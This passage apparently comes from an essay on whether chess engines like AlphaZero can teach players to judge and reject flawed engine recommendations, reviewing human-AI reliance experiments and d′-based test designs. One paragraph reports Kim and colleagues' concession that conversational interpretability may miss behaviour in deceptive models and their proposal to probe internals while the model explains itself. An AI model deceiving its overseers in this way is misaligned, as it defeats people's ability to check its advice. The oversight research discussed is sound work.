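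Fok and Weld compare this with a maze. Finding a path to the exit is slow, but once the AI has drawn one, anybody can check it by tracing it with a finger. If the question is instead which of three exits is closest, one drawn path doesn't help much, because the person would still have to find paths to the other two. They expect an explanation to help here only if it includes the shortest path to each exit.

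Choosing a chess move is like solving the maze with three exits, since a move can be good without being the best. It is also harder in one respect, because a path through a maze is complete proof, while a chess line proves nothing until the player has considered the opponent's other replies. If Black has three reasonable replies at each of four moves, there are 81 lines to consider. A continuation that wins a piece by force is nearly as conclusive as a path drawn through the maze, but AlphaZero's slow regrouping of the queen is much less so.

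A sound line can show that the engine's move is good, but a faulty line doesn't show that the move is bad. Players would have to distinguish a bad move from a good move with a bad explanation.

The experiments on reliance mostly support Fok and Weld. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice that was wrong half of the time. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. After an initial mistake, these participants followed correct advice 39 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the others. They rejected wrong advice 69 per cent of the time, compared with 72. Schemmer and colleagues note that the fall from 72 to 69 was not significant and conclude that the explanations did more than make people rely on all advice more. But the data are also consistent with a fall of about 10 points, so the conclusion is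 rather optimistic.

A newer experiment had a similar result. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, while overrides of wrong advice fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent. If everyone who didn't override the wrong advice accepted it, d′ rose from about 0.27 to 0.35. But the paper found no reliable difference between the effects of explanations on correct and wrong advice, and it cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

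None of this refutes the case for teaching, because Fok and Weld limit their claim to explanations meant to help with single decisions. They treat discovering new knowledge as a separate use of explanations, and suggest that people might learn patterns from a superior AI and apply them later.

The closest test of that idea is *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues, 2023), in which 100 people had to tell apart four species of black bird. Participants took an eight-picture test, classified 16 birds with AI advice that was wrong half the time, then took another eight-picture test. One group also saw example photographs of the species the AI named and of the most similar alternative.

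The group with examples improved by 0.63 pictures between the tests, while the other group got slightly worse. In a statistical model of the whole experiment, people who had learned more were better at rejecting wrong advice. But the evidence is fragile, as the simple correlation was only 0.18, with a p-value of 0.07. When Schemmer and colleagues analysed the groups separately, the link was clear among people without examples, who on average had learned nothing, but not significant among those with examples. People who pay attention probably do better both in a second test and at spotting bad advice, so the link may not come from learning.

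The group with examples rejected wrong advice 75 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the other group. With fewer than 50 people in each group, the true effect could range from a slight fall to a rise of about 20 points. The example photographs also carried true labels from a database, even when the AI's advice was wrong, whereas AlphaZero's examples come only with AlphaZero's own assessment.

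### Letting players question the engine

Schut and colleagues suggest that players in a future study could try their own moves against AlphaZero. A grandmaster who prefers the bishop on e3 could play it there and find out how Black equalises.

The best argument for teaching as a route to oversight may be that people need chess knowledge to judge an engine's moves. A person can't judge a queen sacrifice without some idea of what it gains, and a player who has tried several alternatives knows more about when it works than one who has read a single line. Schemmer and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts corrected an AI's errors better than lay people did. If expertise helps and engines can teach it, better lessons should make people better at overseeing engines.

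Been Kim, who also worked on the grandmaster study, goes further in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a conversation in which a language model tracks what the user understands and adapts its explanations. One imagined example is a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It would identify that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, design puzzles to fit, and answer her questions. Kim and her colleagues argue that without such methods, people may fall further behind the systems they use.

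Kim and colleagues suggest measuring success by how well the player predicts the machine's concept in new positions, or by whether her Elo rating rises. Predicting the concept measures absorbing, because a player who shares the machine's mistakes predicts it perfectly. An Elo rating at least comes from real games, but it wouldn't show whether she can reject a bad recommendation. The proposal is easy to adapt, because in their notation a concept is any property of an input and an output, and "this move is sound" is such a property. If her predictions are scored against the correct values instead of the machine's, the prediction test becomes the test of checking described here.

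According to *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026), results from conversations are hard to reproduce because they depend on the path each conversation takes, and a fluent explanation need not reflect how the system reached its answer. Differences between conversations add variation between players, so the experiment would need larger groups. Unfaithful explanations may matter less in chess than elsewhere, because Fok and Weld are probably right that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. If the tutor says that the pawn on h6 justifies the sacrifice, the player can move the pawn back and check whether the sacrifice still works, however the network chose the move.

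A more serious problem is that the engine answers every question using the same judgement the player is trying to check. If it overrates a knight retreat, it will tend to overrate it in its answers too, and twenty consistent answers may convince her more than one would. But questioning can also expose the error, for example if she plays out the refutation and the engine's evaluation drops sharply after three moves.

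Much depends on whether a player uses the engine to test its claim or to have it explained again. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to trust it more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests that the distrust came before the checking. An experiment with an interactive group should record every move the players try, so that researchers can see whether those who looked for refutations had a higher d′.

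Kim and colleagues concede that their approach suits cooperative models and may miss important behaviour in deceptive ones. For high-stakes safety work, they recommend examining the model's internals. They also suggest combining the two approaches by altering a model's internal activations while it explains itself and looking for contradictions. For example, a chess tutor's explanation of a sacrifice would be in doubt if the engine still chose the move after researchers suppressed the relevant concept vector.

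### Where chess makes the test easier

Almost every step of this design depends on the answer key. Experimenters need it to identify the flawed moves, grade the players' refutations and calculate d′. Few other fields have an answer key as good as the one available in chess.

Chess also meets most of the conditions that psychologists have set for one member of a group to demonstrate a solution to the others. As Fok and Weld summarise them, the group must share a system of rules and have enough information to solve the problem. The member with the answer needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it, and the others must know enough to recognise it as correct. Chess players have complete rules and see the whole board. When the answer comes from an engine, the only serious doubt is whether the players know enough to recognise it as correct. By contrast, a court deciding whether a defendant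 will reoffend doesn't have enough information, and a judge could not verify the prediction even after unlimited study.

Researchers in other fields could use questions whose answers are already known but hidden from the participants, or wait to see how the recommendations turn out. The first method restricts them to problems that somebody has solved. The second is slow, and makes it hard to distinguish bad recommendations from bad luck.

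Errors in the key would also distort the results. The player who accepts 80 per cent of sound moves and 20 per cent of flawed ones has a d′ of 1.68. If the key mislabels 5 per cent of the moves at random, her measured d′ falls to about 1.48, and if it mislabels 20 per cent, her measured d′ falls to 0.94. Such random errors make people look worse at checking than they are, but they do so both before and after the teaching, and a larger sample can partly make up for them.

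Errors that the answer key shares with the system under test are much worse, because players then lose points for correct answers. Several Go engines misjudge rings of stones as KataGo does. If one of them had supplied the answer key, a player who correctly saw that the ring was doomed would have lost a point, and one who had learned KataGo's mistake would have gained one.
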